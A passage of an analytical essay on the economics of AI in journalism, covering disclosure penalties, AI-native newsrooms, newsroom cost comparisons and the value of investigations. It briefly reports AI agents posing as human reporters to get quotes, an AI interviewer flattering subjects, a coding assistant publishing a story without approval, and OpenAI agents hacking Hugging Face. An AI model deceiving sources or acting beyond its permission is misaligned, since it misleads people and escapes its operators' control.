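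The paper illustrates its results with r = 0.3, c = 0.5, β = 0.6 and k = 0.8. Suppose also that AI work is as good as human work (v = 1), that it costs a fifth as much (δ = 0.2), and that there is no penalty. A creator whose viewers value labelled work half as much then makes 0.20 without AI, 0.25 by admitting AI use and 0.35 by hiding it. If viewers value labelled work only a tenth less, the creator makes 0.53 by admitting AI use and 0.48 by hiding it, so honesty is more profitable when the audience doesn't much mind AI.

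A penalty changes the first creator's choice. At p = 0.3, getting caught costs the creator 30% of what a human-made work would earn, and the profit from hiding AI use falls to 0.22, less than the 0.25 from admitting it. The table shows what all creators would do if f were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the model assumes.

| Chance of detection | Penalty | Work without AI | Use AI and hide it | Use AI and admit it |
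|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 6% | 71% | 23% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 31% | 23% | 46% |
| 60% | 0.3 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| 90% | None | 43% | 0% | 57% |

Better detection can have the same effect as a penalty, because viewers punish creators who get caught using AI. Both lead some creators to stop using AI altogether.

The platform, however, sets the penalty to maximise its own profit. With these numbers it would choose about 0.3, just enough to end concealment. As AI work improves, the platform lowers the penalty and eventually drops it, because labels make viewers value good AI work less, which reduces the platform's commission. At that stage, more accurate detection also lowers the platform's profit. A disclosure rule benefits the platform only when AI's quality and cost savings are both moderate, and it always reduces creators' total profit.

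The model fits an established YouTuber better than a content farm. In it, each creator has one piece of work and a reputation to protect, whereas a bulk publisher can abandon an account with little money in it and open another. The model also assumes that creators who are wrongly flagged by the platform can appeal successfully and lose nothing by it, so it leaves out the main harm to honest users.

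Amazon's private declarations give authors less reason to lie about using AI, because buyers never see them. Admitting AI use doesn't reduce an author's sales, so any penalty for lying makes honesty the better choice. An author might still lie for fear that Amazon will later use the answer to rank or remove books.

### Lists of sites to avoid

Advertisers can cut a site's revenue per view by refusing to buy space on it, using lists such as NewsGuard's to decide which sites to avoid. But a list protects the advertisers on board long before it hurts the site. Suppose three advertisers bid $3.00, $2.50 and $2.00 per thousand impressions. If the highest bidder starts using the list, the space sells for $2.50 and the site loses only 17% of its revenue. The price would have to fall to 60 cents before the 2-cent article stopped making money, so nearly every bidder would have to leave.

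An advertising exchange can remove all the bids for a site's ad space at once by refusing to deal with the site. But the exchange earns a cut of every sale, so it has much the same conflict of interest as a platform. Google, for instance, served most of the ads that NewsGuard found on AI-written sites in 2023.

Operators can also replace a listed site cheaply. If a new one costs $40 to set up and earns $2 a day, it recovers its cost in 20 days. Weedon and colleagues note that such ratings work best for stable publishers, while much AI slop has no lasting identity.

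An advertiser that buys only from a list of approved sites doesn't have to keep finding and blocking new content farms. The ANA found that a few hundred sites could reach most of a campaign's audience, which suggests that the list could be short. This approach would keep the advertiser's money from new content farms, but also from new local newspapers that hadn't yet been approved.

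## How to judge which newsroom tasks AI can do

Even if filler is kept out of feeds and ad auctions, somebody still has to find news like the council contract. A story like that involves many kinds of work, so it is easier to judge what AI can do by looking at each task separately.

### Three questions to ask of each task

Begin by listing everything that somebody has to do before the story can appear, starting with noticing that there is a story at all. Then ask three questions about each task:

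- Where does the information come from? It might be in a public record, a private file or somebody's memory, or visible only to a person standing in the street.
- Can someone check the result? Comparing a figure with a document takes a minute, but a claim about a politician's motives may never be settled.
- Who has to be persuaded to talk, or to hand something over?

AI is most likely to manage a task alone when the information is already online, a document can confirm the result and nobody has to be persuaded to talk. If the result is hard to check but the other two conditions hold, AI can still make a first pass, but a person has to decide whether to believe it. If someone has to be persuaded, AI's usefulness depends on whether that person would talk to software, or at least to the outlet that runs it.

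Reporters can check what software found more easily than what it missed. If an agent reports that a contract went to a councillor's brother, a reporter can look up the contract and the company's owners. If it reports that nothing in 5,000 contracts looks odd, the reporter would have to read them all to be sure. A quicker test is to run the agent on contracts a reporter has already examined by hand. If the reporter found 20 suspicious ones and the agent picks out 18 of them, it probably finds around 90% of such contracts, though with only 20 to test on, the true figure could be anywhere from about 70% to 99%.

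Which newsroom tasks AI can do may change even if the AI stays the same. For example, once a council starts streaming its meetings, nobody has to attend just to report what the members said.

### Applying the questions to three stories

The table breaks down three news stories: a council meeting that has a transcript, a company's quarterly results, and an investigation in which an engineer secretly tells a reporter that managers have faked safety tests.

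| Story | Task | Where the information is | What can confirm it | Who needs persuading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council meeting | Report speeches and votes | Transcript | Recording, minutes | Nobody |
| Council meeting | Spot an odd contract | Contracts, company records | The same documents | Nobody |
| Council meeting | Learn why a councillor abstained | The councillor's head | Colleagues' accounts | Councillor, colleagues |
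| Company results | Report profit and sales | Published accounts | Published accounts | Nobody |
| Company results | Explain a fall in orders | Customers, suppliers, staff | Other people's accounts | Customers, suppliers, staff |
| Investigation | Obtain the test records | The engineer | Other staff, original files | The engineer |
| Investigation | Search the records for copied results | The records | The records | Nobody else |
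| Investigation | Get the company's answer | Managers | The records, the engineer | Managers |

An LLM can turn a transcript of a council meeting into a decent report within minutes. Much of the remaining risk comes from errors in the transcript, which may misspell a name, attribute a remark to the wrong speaker or leave out a show of hands. An AI agent could also compare the list of councillors with the directors of every company the council mentions, although a person might still have to confirm any family link. The transcript won't include any agreement the councillors reached privately before the meeting.

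Company results suit automation even better, as AP found with its templates. LLMs extend automation from figures to text. They can compare this year's list of business risks with last year's, or identify an investor's question about orders that the chief executive never answered. *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) reports that Reuters uses automation to speed up its financial reporting, but its journalists verify all AI-generated content before publication. That seems sensible, since a wrong profit figure can move a share price before anyone corrects it. If a company would rather not discuss a fall in orders, a reporter has to find a customer who has stopped buying and ask why.

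The investigation can't start until the engineer trusts someone. The engineer could lose their job, and will want to know who else will see the files and what the reporter will do if a court demands the engineer's name. An LLM could type a promise of secrecy, but the promise is worth little unless a person will accept the consequences of keeping it, which can include jail. Once the engineer hands over 10,000 test records, software becomes very useful because it can search them for results that somebody copied from one test to the next. The newsroom has to choose carefully where to run that software, because putting the files into an outside company's system creates another copy, which might leak or which a court might demand.

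### How AI-native newsrooms divide the work

Jindex.ai, a database built by the Ukrainian journalist Katya Gorchinskaya, lists about 30 AI-native newsrooms worldwide. Kahn (2026) interviewed the people behind five of them for *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, published by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in October. The study's descriptions of the outlets therefore come mostly from their founders, and nobody audited the outlets' accuracy for the study.

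Ryan Merket, an entrepreneur and investor, launched RuntimeWire in May 2026 to cover technology and startups in the United States. Its AI agents watch thousands of feeds for anything new, transcribe recordings, summarise long documents, do research and write the articles. Merket sets the priorities and decides which kinds of story the system can publish automatically, and every article carries his name.

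RuntimeWire published 1,627 articles in its first 11 weeks, or 21 a day, according to figures Merket sent to Ingram, who reports them in *A replay of the "are bloggers journalists?" debate but with AI*. Those articles were 2.3% of the 71,796 stories written in that time. That is more than 900 stories a day, too many for one person to read, so software must do most of the rejecting. Wright (2026), in *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?*, quotes the site's ethics page as saying that the process "starts and ends with people". Ingram says that many articles go out automatically or with minimal oversight. Both statements can be true if "people" includes someone who wrote the rules weeks earlier.

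Redazione Zero, an Italian general-news site, goes further and publishes without any human approval. Its working day has five steps:

1. Two agents, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, gather news independently of each other.
2. Automated checks filter what they have found.
3. The system selects stories and writes them, following a public editorial charter.
4. Separate AI verifiers check the facts and block any article in which they detect a mistake.
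5. An AI editor writes an editorial explaining the day's choices.

Two independent agents are a useful safeguard against one model's errors, but they offer less protection when both have read the same false report.

Emilio Salmeri, the software developer who publishes the site, sets the rules but doesn't choose, review or approve stories. After publication, readers can challenge an article and get a response within 48 hours, and Salmeri makes the final decision on corrections and withdrawals, according to *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The site has published four corrections.

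The charter bans crime and court reporting, medical advice, dosage information and the identification of minors. Salmeri told Kahn that the strictest rules apply where his own responsibility is greatest. They also cover many of the stories in which a mistake could seriously harm someone, for example by naming the wrong person as a suspect. The bans are a responsible choice for a site that publishes without human approval, but they mean that Redazione Zero has given up crime and court reporting, two staples of a general newspaper.

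The other three outlets focus on local news. Moj Kraj, in Croatia, covers more than 124 localities using over 2,000 sources. Each draft gets a score for neutrality and other qualities. Only 20 to 30 of roughly 100 drafts a day pass the threshold, or about one story per locality every four to six days. A neutrality score can catch slanted drafts but can miss false statements that are neutrally worded.

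The Tucson Daily Brief, in Arizona, automatically publishes routine items collected from other sites' feeds and has a person review anything riskier. Its founder, Nicholas De Leon, also uses what he calls a "live AI reporter" to draft articles about town halls. He says the drafts are about 90% ready, and he edits and fact-checks every one. Finishing the remaining 10% may well take more than a tenth of the total time, because it includes fact-checking the whole draft.

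Olivier Robichaud, the editor-in-chief, is the only human hire at Journal Métro in Montreal. He verifies each AI-generated draft before publication, so, unlike Redazione Zero, the outlet can responsibly publish only as much as he has time to check.

### Testing the RuntimeWire scoop

The best-known story from any of these outlets came from Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, in August 2026. OpenAI staff gave a talk about how the company's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and revealed that the agents had discussed the attack on a message board. RuntimeWire had nobody at the conference but published the news more than three hours before Wired, which had journalists there.

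Setting out who did what, in order, makes it easier to judge what the scoop proves.

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Investigate the incident and decide to disclose it | OpenAI |
| Give the talk, with a live transcript | OpenAI staff and the organisers |
| Post about the talk on X | An OpenAI executive |
| Notice the post and find the transcript | Merket |
| Decide that the disclosure was news and supply the transcript | Merket |
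| Compare it with official material and records of the incident | RuntimeWire's agents |
| Write and edit the article | RuntimeWire's agents |
| Judge that the evidence was strong enough to publish | Merket |

The first version went live about six minutes after Merket supplied the transcript. 商傳媒's *AI驅動新聞網站搶先揭露科技消息 人機協作模式引發媒體業討論* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains that he got it from the talk's live captions, which he found through a QR code in a photo that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had posted. Spotting the code was good reporting by a person. Roush, writing for Talking Biz News, quotes Merket as telling Wired that he "was moving really fast" because he knew that reporters in the audience wanted the story too. No AI agent found the captions on this occasion, though one that watched executives' posts and followed every link might have done so without him.

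The case is good evidence that agents can write and check a technical story very quickly. It is much weaker evidence that they can uncover anything, because OpenAI had chosen to reveal the information in front of an audience. Without RuntimeWire, the public would have learned the same facts about three hours later. The agents' checks could also confirm only that OpenAI had made the statement, since the company held most of the evidence about what its agents had done. (Wired's reporters had much the same problem that afternoon.)

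Ingram, who has covered technology for many years, found the article clear and comprehensive and wouldn't have guessed that software wrote it. Wright thought it was flat and mechanical, with none of the insight or investigative depth of many human-run newsrooms. Both knew it was machine-written when they judged it.

Two less famous RuntimeWire stories are better evidence that its system can find news. Merket told Ingram that the site was first to report two lawsuits. In one, X accused a former manager of bribery over restoring scam accounts. In the other, an Apple engineer says the company fired him for refusing to send customers' device IDs to AT&T. A court filing can go unread for days, so a site that notices one may tell the public something it would otherwise have missed. But Merket is the source for the claim that his site was first, and Ingram couldn't tell how much of the Apple story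 a human editor had written. The filings also contain one side's allegations, so software can use them to confirm that X made the accusation, but not that the accusation is true.

### Searching, monitoring and analysing records

AI has done more to uncover new information at the New York Times, where the agents don't write stories. On 30 January 2026, the US Department of Justice released about three million pages of files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender. Reading them at a minute a page would take one person about 24 years of full-time work.

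*Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent that the newspaper used instead. A reporter types a question in ordinary language. An LLM plans the search and turns the question into database queries, which run on the Epstein files, the newspaper's archive and a collection of Epstein headlines from other outlets. The reporter gets an answer with citations and can open the original pages. The archive and headlines help reporters check whether anyone has already published the finding.

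Another part of the system, called Diff, looks for near-identical pages. The government had released some pages more than once with different passages blacked out, so a name hidden in one copy might be visible in another. Comparing two copies is easy, but finding them by hand among three million pages would be close to impossible.

*New York Times folds newsroom AI agents into one tool* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that more than 100 journalists asked the system about 4,500 questions between February and mid-June, and that it contributed to at least 20 published stories. That is about 225 questions per story. Most of the leads failed when reporters checked them. *Media Monitor* (2026), an account of a forum on AI and investigative journalism, quotes the team's argument that its verification standard "worked precisely because most leads did not survive it".

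A high failure rate is tolerable when reporters can check the AI's output quickly. If they check 100 leads at half an hour each and ten hold up, each real finding takes five hours, far less than reading the files would. The same failure rate would be disastrous at an outlet that published the leads unchecked.

These figures come from the Times's own staff, and "contributed to" could mean anything from a central discovery to a confirmed date. They also don't show how much the system missed. Still, this is strong evidence that AI can do part of original reporting, since it helped reporters find newsworthy facts buried in the files. It couldn't have done so if the government had withheld the files. The paper's newer tool, News Agent, helps reporters draft freedom of information requests, but an official still decides whether to grant them.

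Monitoring works in a similar way. Willison (2026) quotes a Nieman Lab article about another Times tool, the "Manosphere Report", which uses LLMs to transcribe and summarise new episodes of dozens of podcasts. The report gave journalists one of the first signs that conservative media was turning against the US administration, and Zach Seward of the Times said there was a direct link between that sign and the paper's decision to start covering the shift. The podcasts were public, but few reporters have time to listen to dozens of them.

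AI's ability to judge which leads deserve a reporter's time is harder to test. In *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (2025), OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini accurately picked out examples of AI use from articles, reports and press releases, but they overrated vague descriptions of novel technology and underrated concrete cases with a clear effect on people. Those models are long out of date, so their results don't show what current ones can do. A newsroom could repeat the comparison by having a reporter and a current model rank the same 100 leads, then checking which ones become stories.

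Agents can also analyse data. *Data Journalist Agent* (2026) presents a system that turns a dataset into an illustrated article whose claims readers and editors can verify. A small newsroom team can spend weeks on one such article. In the paper's division of work, agents do the calculations and graphics, and people provide the perspective and editorial judgement. According to the paper, companies already producing news with agents, such as CitizenPortal and Locunity, give readers and editors no reliable way to trace a number to its source. The answer to the second question, whether someone can check the result, therefore depends partly on how the system is designed.

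A trial from July 2026 covers a wider range of work. *Robo-Reporters* (2026) gave AI agents 50 journalism tasks, ten at each of five levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, agents had to confirm a specific claim. At the next levels, they had to summarise recent events, build timelines, and judge the credibility of sources. At the hardest, they had to find conflicts of interest and other connections that weren't obvious, similar to the link between the councillor and the road-repair company.

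The researchers worked out the correct answers themselves, so an agent that found a real connection they had missed might lose marks for it. Each level had ten tasks, so a single task changes the success rate for that level by ten percentage points. More importantly, every task relied on public web sources, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether an agent could get a document that isn't online or persuade anyone to talk.

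### Whether people will talk to an agent

Software can already conduct an interview. Amanda Hoover, a reporter at Business Insider, built an agent with voice software from ElevenLabs, sent it into live virtual interviews, and told the subjects it was an AI agent. It flattered them and skipped follow-up questions, according to *The bots can write. Nobody will talk* (Pachal, 2026). A better-designed agent might avoid both faults. But the subjects had agreed to talk because they knew Hoover and because the interviews were an experiment about AI, so the test is weak evidence of how strangers would react.

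An AI agent called Winnie applied for a freelance job at Pachal's publication, The Media Copilot, claiming that it could interview people for case studies. It then reported that it had sent 113 emails to 63 organisations. It had received one reply, from Pachal, and had done no interviews. If each organisation had even a 5% chance of agreeing, there would be only about a 4% chance that none of the 63 would agree.

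That result is dismal, but it comes from one agent with no reputation, and plenty of unknown human freelancers get ignored too. A fair test would have a reporter and an openly identified agent send the same requests, each writing once on behalf of a well-known newspaper and once as a stranger. That would separate the effect of being a machine from the effect of being unknown.

AI agents seem to have an easier time getting quotes when they hide that they are AI. According to Pachal, an investigation by the newsletter Model Republic found that an outlet called The Wire by Acutus used agents posing as human reporters to collect quotes from real experts. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* reports that the site's system had fields for background information and for questions the AI interviewer should ask. People did only one of the five steps in its editorial review, and the whole review took a median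 of 44 seconds. The case suggests that agents can ask good enough questions to get usable answers. But a newsroom can't build its reporting on deceiving its sources if it wants people to rely on it.

Admitting the use of AI can also reduce trust. Pachal cites 13 experiments by University of Arizona researchers, with more than 5,000 participants, in which disclosure consistently had this effect, even when the AI had only helped with a scheduling email. The experiments weren't about journalists' sources, who often have more to lose than someone arranging a meeting.

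### How much more newsrooms could automate

There is good reason to expect much more automation, because many reporting tasks need only a record and someone to read it, and more of public life now leaves a record. Councils stream their meetings, courts put filings online, and politicians talk for hours on podcasts. With each new source, agents can do more work that used to require a reporter's presence or that nobody did.

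Many sources also want publicity, and for them the size of the audience matters more than whether the interviewer is human. A press officer with a product to announce, or a campaigner with a petition, would probably answer an AI agent if the outlet's readers mattered to them. Publishing quickly helps attract an audience, and Ingram expects any site that can publish market-moving news in six minutes to find one. He also thinks AI will take over entry-level reporting jobs. If he is right, fewer young reporters will build contacts, and newsrooms may later run short of people whom sources trust.

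The opposing case rests on stories that somebody wants to keep quiet. People who do wrong often avoid creating records, and an AI agent can't search records that don't exist. The engineer in the earlier example has to take a personal risk, and is more likely to take it for somebody who shares some of it. Physical presence matters for similar reasons. A reporter at a flooded village can notice that the official rescue boats never came and talk to people who would never have thought to contact a newspaper.

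Cheap agents may even make it harder to get access to sources. A phone call from a reporter shows that someone thought the story was worth an hour of their time, whereas an agent can send 113 emails for almost nothing. Pachal asks why anyone should spend time on a request when the person behind the agent didn't think it was worth their own time. If thousands of agents start asking for interviews, they will probably overload organisations, as bulk publishing overloads readers, and lead them to ignore more requests from everyone they don't know, including honest freelancers.

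Some news executives already plan around this division. Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, asks in CJR's *Axios wants to save local news with AI* whether AI could automate everything a local market needs "other than the journalist and the journalism itself". Nguyen and colleagues argue that agents serve newsrooms better as tools for exploring source material than as autonomous writers. Their project supports using agents to explore sources, but it didn't test autonomous writers. VandeHei's distinction is also hard to maintain, because searching three million pages for a hidden name is journalism, and software now does much of that searching.

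Even if humans still handle all access to sources, newsrooms may need fewer people for each story. Suppose an investigation takes a reporter 40 hours of reading records and drafting, and 20 hours of meeting people and checking what they say. If AI agents took over the reading and drafting, the reporter could do three investigations in the time one takes now. Time spent checking the agents' work would reduce that gain and could eliminate it.

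## How to compare the cost of an AI-written story and a reported one

A publisher can compare the two costs by listing the tasks behind a story, estimating how many hours a person spends on each with and without AI, and multiplying those hours by the cost of an hour. The hours with AI should include checking its draft, which people often forget to count.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put reporters' median pay at $60,280 a year in May 2024. Wagedex's *News Analysts, Reporters, and Journalists in New York-Newark-Jersey City*, which republishes the bureau's data, gives a national median of $62,200 for May 2025, or about $30 an hour. Benefits and payroll taxes might add a third, so $40 is a reasonable estimate for the cost of an hour of a reporter's time.

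The table uses that rate for two made-up stories. One needs interviews, and the other reports a two-hour council meeting from a public transcript.

| Task | Reported story | Reported story with AI drafting | Transcript story | Transcript story written by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read documents or follow the meeting | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | None |
| Interview people | 3 hours | 3 hours | None | None |
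| Write | 2 hours | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours | None |
| Check | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Total time | 8 hours | 7 hours | 4 hours | 20 minutes |
| Cost | $320 | $280 | $160 | $13 |

For the reported story, AI saves an hour and a half of writing but adds half an hour of checking, which cuts the cost by $40, or 12.5%. For the transcript story, AI cuts the cost by 92%, because a person only has to check the result. Using the LLM adds a few cents to the cost of each story.

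A lower wage would reduce all four costs but wouldn't change the percentages, which depend on how much of the work is writing. In the council-contract investigation from the first section, the reporter spent four of 60 hours writing, so even free and flawless drafting would have saved only $140 of the $3,000.

Nicholas De Leon's Tucson Daily Brief uses AI to draft reports on town meetings, but it also publishes stories that need interviews. To find out whether Costco was coming to a nearby town, De Leon had to ask the town, the developer and the company himself, and he used AI only to help write up the answers, according to The Sam Ellis Show's *The Newsroom They’re Trying to Build* (2026).

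The saving is 12.5% if AI only drafts the story. If an agent also read the documents, and the reporter spent half an hour checking what it found, the reported story would take 5.5 hours and cost $220, a saving of 31%. Interviews would take up more than half of the remaining time.

### What checking costs

Twenty minutes is enough to check the names, votes and figures in a short draft against the transcript, but finding what the draft left out requires reading the whole transcript. A two-hour meeting produces about 18,000 words, which take 72 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Adding that time raises the cost of the AI-written transcript story from $13 to $61 and reduces the saving from 92% to 62%.

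De Leon checks each draft against the transcript, but his transcription software sometimes gets Spanish-language names wrong. Checking a name carefully therefore requires going back to the recording or to another record.

An outlet that skips the check saves $13 a story. Suppose a published error takes eight hours to fix and costs $320. Skipping the check then saves money unless it lets through more than one extra error in every 24 stories. That sum leaves out legal costs, lost readers and the harm to anybody the story gets wrong, so it is a bad reason to skip the check, but it helps explain why a low-budget site might. De Leon had to fix one such error after a coding assistant published his feature on proposed school closures without his specific approval. The feature included a school that the district had already taken off the list. He withdrew the story, published a replacement, and now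 has to approve anything the assistant changes on the public site.

The best evidence about time saved comes from Cleveland.com and its newspaper, the Plain Dealer. Since January 2026, reporters there have been able to send their notes and quotes to an AI "rewrite desk", where an editor has an LLM draft the story. The editor checks the draft, then the reporter checks it again, especially the quotes, which the LLM is most likely to get wrong. Leila Atassi, who oversees the desk, told Columbia Journalism Review that reporters were producing as many stories as before and had gained a day a week to report in the field (*In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News*, 2026).

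A day a week is 20%, more than the 12.5% in the example. But that figure is a manager's estimate from about six weeks into an experiment, and it leaves out the editor's pay, which was advertised at $65,000 to $70,000 a year under the title *AI Rewrite Specialist*. One day a week of a median reporter's time costs $12,440 a year, so the desk has to free a day a week for six reporters to cover the editor's salary.

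The editor's time is limited too. Reporters covering three outlying counties now have to file four stories a day with AI's help, and some of these stories are little more than rewritten press releases (Oremus and Nover, 2026, *A newspaper has a new star writer. It isn't human*). If six reporters worked at that rate, the editor would have 20 minutes per story to prompt the LLM, edit the draft and check it.

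One staff member told Oremus and Nover that the AI-written stories had minimal guardrails, despite the paper's claims of thorough editing and fact-checking. Chris Quinn, who edits the paper, disputes this and says that a reporter and an editor review every story. If the staff member is right, part of the day that Cleveland's reporters gained came from leaving out checks.

### Daily News and the price of a town paper

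A publisher can cut costs much further by doing without reporters. Paul Allen, who co-founded the genealogy site Ancestry.com, started Citizen Portal in 2023. It collects government documents and transcripts of public meetings, and uses AI to pick out and summarise what seems newsworthy. In October 2026 he launched Daily News, which lets people set up an online paper for their town and fill it with AI-written articles based on that material.

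Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating Local News*, published in December 2026, counted 45 titles. Thirty-four had a human editor, and the other 11 carried a notice saying that they were automated editions with no local editor yet. Employees of Allen's companies run some of the titles. The software also does the marketing, approaches local businesses for advertising and makes clips for social media. Allen says that 210 people have applied to edit a paper for their hometown, and he expects to cover thousands of communities within a few months. They need no experience in journalism, according to the company's website, which is quoted by Hutchins (2026) in *AI ‘newsroom’ coming to your town in Colorado?*

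Readers pay to subscribe, and the editor decides how many articles they can read free. The editor pays Daily News a monthly fee that depends on the town's population and starts at $299. Once subscriptions have covered the fee, the platform takes half of any further revenue. That gives:

subscribers needed = (monthly fee + 2 × editor's monthly pay) / monthly subscription price

The pay counts twice because the editor has to bring in $2 to keep $1.

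An editor might do as much work as Omar Billawala, a part-time contracts attorney who spends four to six hours a day running the San Jose, San Francisco and Oakland papers. At five hours a day, 22 days a month, he would spend about 37 hours a month on each paper, worth $1,100 at $30 an hour. The table shows how many subscribers one paper would need at the minimum fee and each of three assumed prices. Papers in big cities presumably pay more than the minimum.

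| Assumed monthly price | To cover the $299 fee | To pay an editor for 37 hours a month | To pay a full-time editor $62,200 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 60 | 500 | 2,134 |
| $10 | 30 | 250 | 1,067 |
| $15 | 20 | 167 | 712 |

A town of 10,000 people has about 4,000 households. At $10 a month, fewer than 1% of them would have to subscribe to cover the fee, but more than a quarter to support a full-time editor. Allen says people are signing up from towns with only a few hundred residents. Towns that small might cover the fee, but they won't support an editor's salary.

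The platform's share makes a large difference. *'We are profitable because our business model is dead simple'* describes DAN, an ad-free neighbourhood newsletter that Peter Rice runs with his wife and father and sends to some 500 subscribers. At $10 each, 500 subscriptions would bring in $5,000 a month. An independent publisher would keep all of that before costs, while a Daily News editor would keep $2,350. Advertising could narrow the gap, and in its recruiting email the company tells would-be editors to pursue newsletter sponsors and local ads before subscriptions.

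Splitting the revenue also gives editors less reason to do their own reporting. If an editor puts $320 worth of time into a story, it has to bring in $640, or 64 extra monthly subscriptions at $10, before the editor breaks even. Asking the AI for another meeting summary costs the editor almost nothing. Billawala has little time for reporting in any case, since his five hours a day allow 100 minutes for each paper, or ten minutes per article if a paper published ten a day.

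### When a rival rewrites the story

An outlet that pays for reporting may not recover the first-copy cost if rivals rewrite its stories. News sites copied each other heavily long before LLMs. *The Production of Information in an Online World* (Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, 2017) covers everything that 86 French news outlets published online in 2013, along with Reuters' reports in French, about 2.5 million documents in all.

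The researchers first worked out which documents were about the same event. Their software described each document by the words that set it apart from the rest and grouped documents with similar descriptions. It closed a group after a day without a new document. The researchers kept only groups of more than ten documents from at least two outlets, which left about 25,000 events. A second program then compared each article with everything published earlier about the same event and marked identical passages.

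After one outlet broke a story, others took an average of 169 minutes to publish it, but less than four minutes in a quarter of cases. Only 32.6% of the text was original, so each original passage appeared about three times. Outlets had paid for some of the copied text through news agency subscriptions, which let them reuse the agencies' reports. Excluding agency material, the average copying rate was still 16%, and outlets named the competitor they had copied in only 3.4% of documents.

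Readers partly made up for this by favoring original articles. An article with an originality rate 50 percentage points higher got 40% more shares on Facebook and an estimated 45% more readers. Original text made up about a third of what the outlets published but between 45% and 61% of what people read. Cagé and colleagues think that readers who use several sites tend to move to the one with the original story, and they found some signs that a reputation for original work attracts readers in the longer run. The researchers estimated each article's readership from its shares and its site's daily traffic.

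Suppose that 200,000 people read some version of the council-contract story and that each brings in 4 cents for the outlet they read. The story is then worth $8,000 to all the outlets together, and the paper that broke it needs 37.5% of the readers to recover the $3,000 it spent. If readers chose at random and the paper got 33%, it would take in $2,640 and lose $360. If enough readers preferred the original to give the paper 45%, it would make $600, and with 61% it would make $1,880.

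AI rewriting could weaken that preference. When a French outlet copied an article in 2013, it reproduced only 9.4% of the text on average, so readers had good reason to look for the original. An LLM can reword the whole article for a few cents, which makes the copy a much closer substitute. Cagé and colleagues also found that outlets benefited less from originality when competitors copied them more. Their software detects only identical passages, so repeating the study today would understate the copying. Publishers also have trouble finding reworded copies, and they have a weaker legal case against them.

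Cheap rewriting also changes which stories are worth copying. Only 20% of local newspapers' documents belonged to one of the 25,000 events, compared with more than half of those from national papers, radio and television. In 2013 hardly any other outlet wanted a story about a small town's drains, but it may now be worth copying for a site that covers every town in a state and pays a few cents an article.

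Speed matters less, because outlets could already copy and paste a story within four minutes. AI also helps outlets reuse their own reporting. Cleveland.com turns its reporters' podcasts into articles, which drew more than 10 million page views in 2025, according to Quinn. At a hypothetical $5 per thousand views, those articles would bring in more than $50,000 from reporting the paper had already paid for.

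### What the public gains from an investigation

Even if nobody copies an investigation, its publisher earns only a small part of its value. The economist James Hamilton estimated both amounts for several newspaper series in his 2016 book *Democracy's Detectives*.

The Washington Post's series "Deadly Force" revealed that police in Washington, D.C., shot and killed more people per resident than police in other large US cities, as Hamilton explains in Nieman Reports. Fewer people died in police shootings afterwards. *A cost-benefit analysis of accountability journalism* (2016) gives the main figures. Hamilton counted eight lives saved a year at $9.2 million each, or $73.6 million, and subtracted the $4.2 million the police spent on training officers in the use of force. The remaining $69.4 million is about $140 for every dollar of the $487,000 the Post spent.

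The $9.2 million is the value of a "statistical life", which economists derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. Nobody receives it as cash, so the Post could not collect a share.

Hamilton's other example is a 2008 series by the News and Observer in North Carolina. He told Columbia Journalism Review that the paper spent six months and $216,500 on it (*Book aims to pin down economic return on investigative reporting*, 2017). The series found that courts had convicted 580 people of killing someone while on probation between 2000 and 2008. The state changed its probation laws, policies, spending and staff. Hamilton estimated $287 in net benefits for each dollar of reporting in the first full year of the reforms, or about $62 million. The paper could have nearly doubled its newsroom with a tenth of that.

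But only 6% of the state's households paid for the print edition, and the other 94% benefited from safer probation without paying the paper. To recover $216,500 from new readers at $10 a month, the paper would have needed about 1,800 people to subscribe because of the series and stay for a year.

These returns are far above average because Hamilton studied investigations that worked. Among some 12,000 entries to an investigative journalism competition, nearly 15% led to investigations by others and slightly more than 1% to new laws. It is also hard to know how many of the eight lives a year the police would have saved without the series. But even if only one investigation in 100 returned $287 per dollar and the other 99 achieved nothing, the average return would still be $2.87 per dollar spent.

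AI could make investigations cheaper, and Hamilton was optimistic in 2017 that data and algorithms would cut the cost of discovering stories. If agents had halved the cost of the probation series, the paper would have needed about 900 new subscribers instead of 1,800. More investigations would pay for themselves at that price, though many worth millions to the public still wouldn't. Routine news is getting cheaper too, so original work may do more to make a paper stand out. Hamilton saw that advantage in original work even before LLMs, according to Poynter (2016). When subscriptions don't cover the cost, somebody has to subsidise the reporting. Digital nonprofit newsrooms in the US already depend on donors, since their earned revenue covers only a quarter to a third of operating costs, according to a study described by Local News Industry Pulse.

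### Towns with no newspaper

The best argument for automated local news is that many council meetings would otherwise get no coverage. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Rise of AI Local News* (2025), Tom Cochran and David Mortlock had the idea for their AI news startup after moving to a small town in Maine, where they could watch the council online but there was far too much to follow. At $13 a report, covering 100 meetings a year costs about $1,300, which a volunteer could pay.

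Meeting summaries can also lead to better stories. In Cleveland, a tool that scans school board transcripts alerted the reporter Hannah Drown to overcrowding at a high school. She wrote about it, then wrote a longer feature on how growth was straining a farming community. Both stories depended on the paper having a reporter to follow up on the alert.

The earlier costs give a rough idea of what a town loses without a reporter. A full-time reporter works about 2,080 hours a year. If she covers 100 meetings by hand, at four hours each, she has time for 210 reported stories. If AI writes the meeting reports and drafts the rest, she has time for 292, or 39% more. A site that publishes only the automated meeting reports spends about $1,300 instead of $83,200, but it publishes no reported stories. It would leave out work like the News and Observer's count of killings by people on probation, which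 took six months of reporting.

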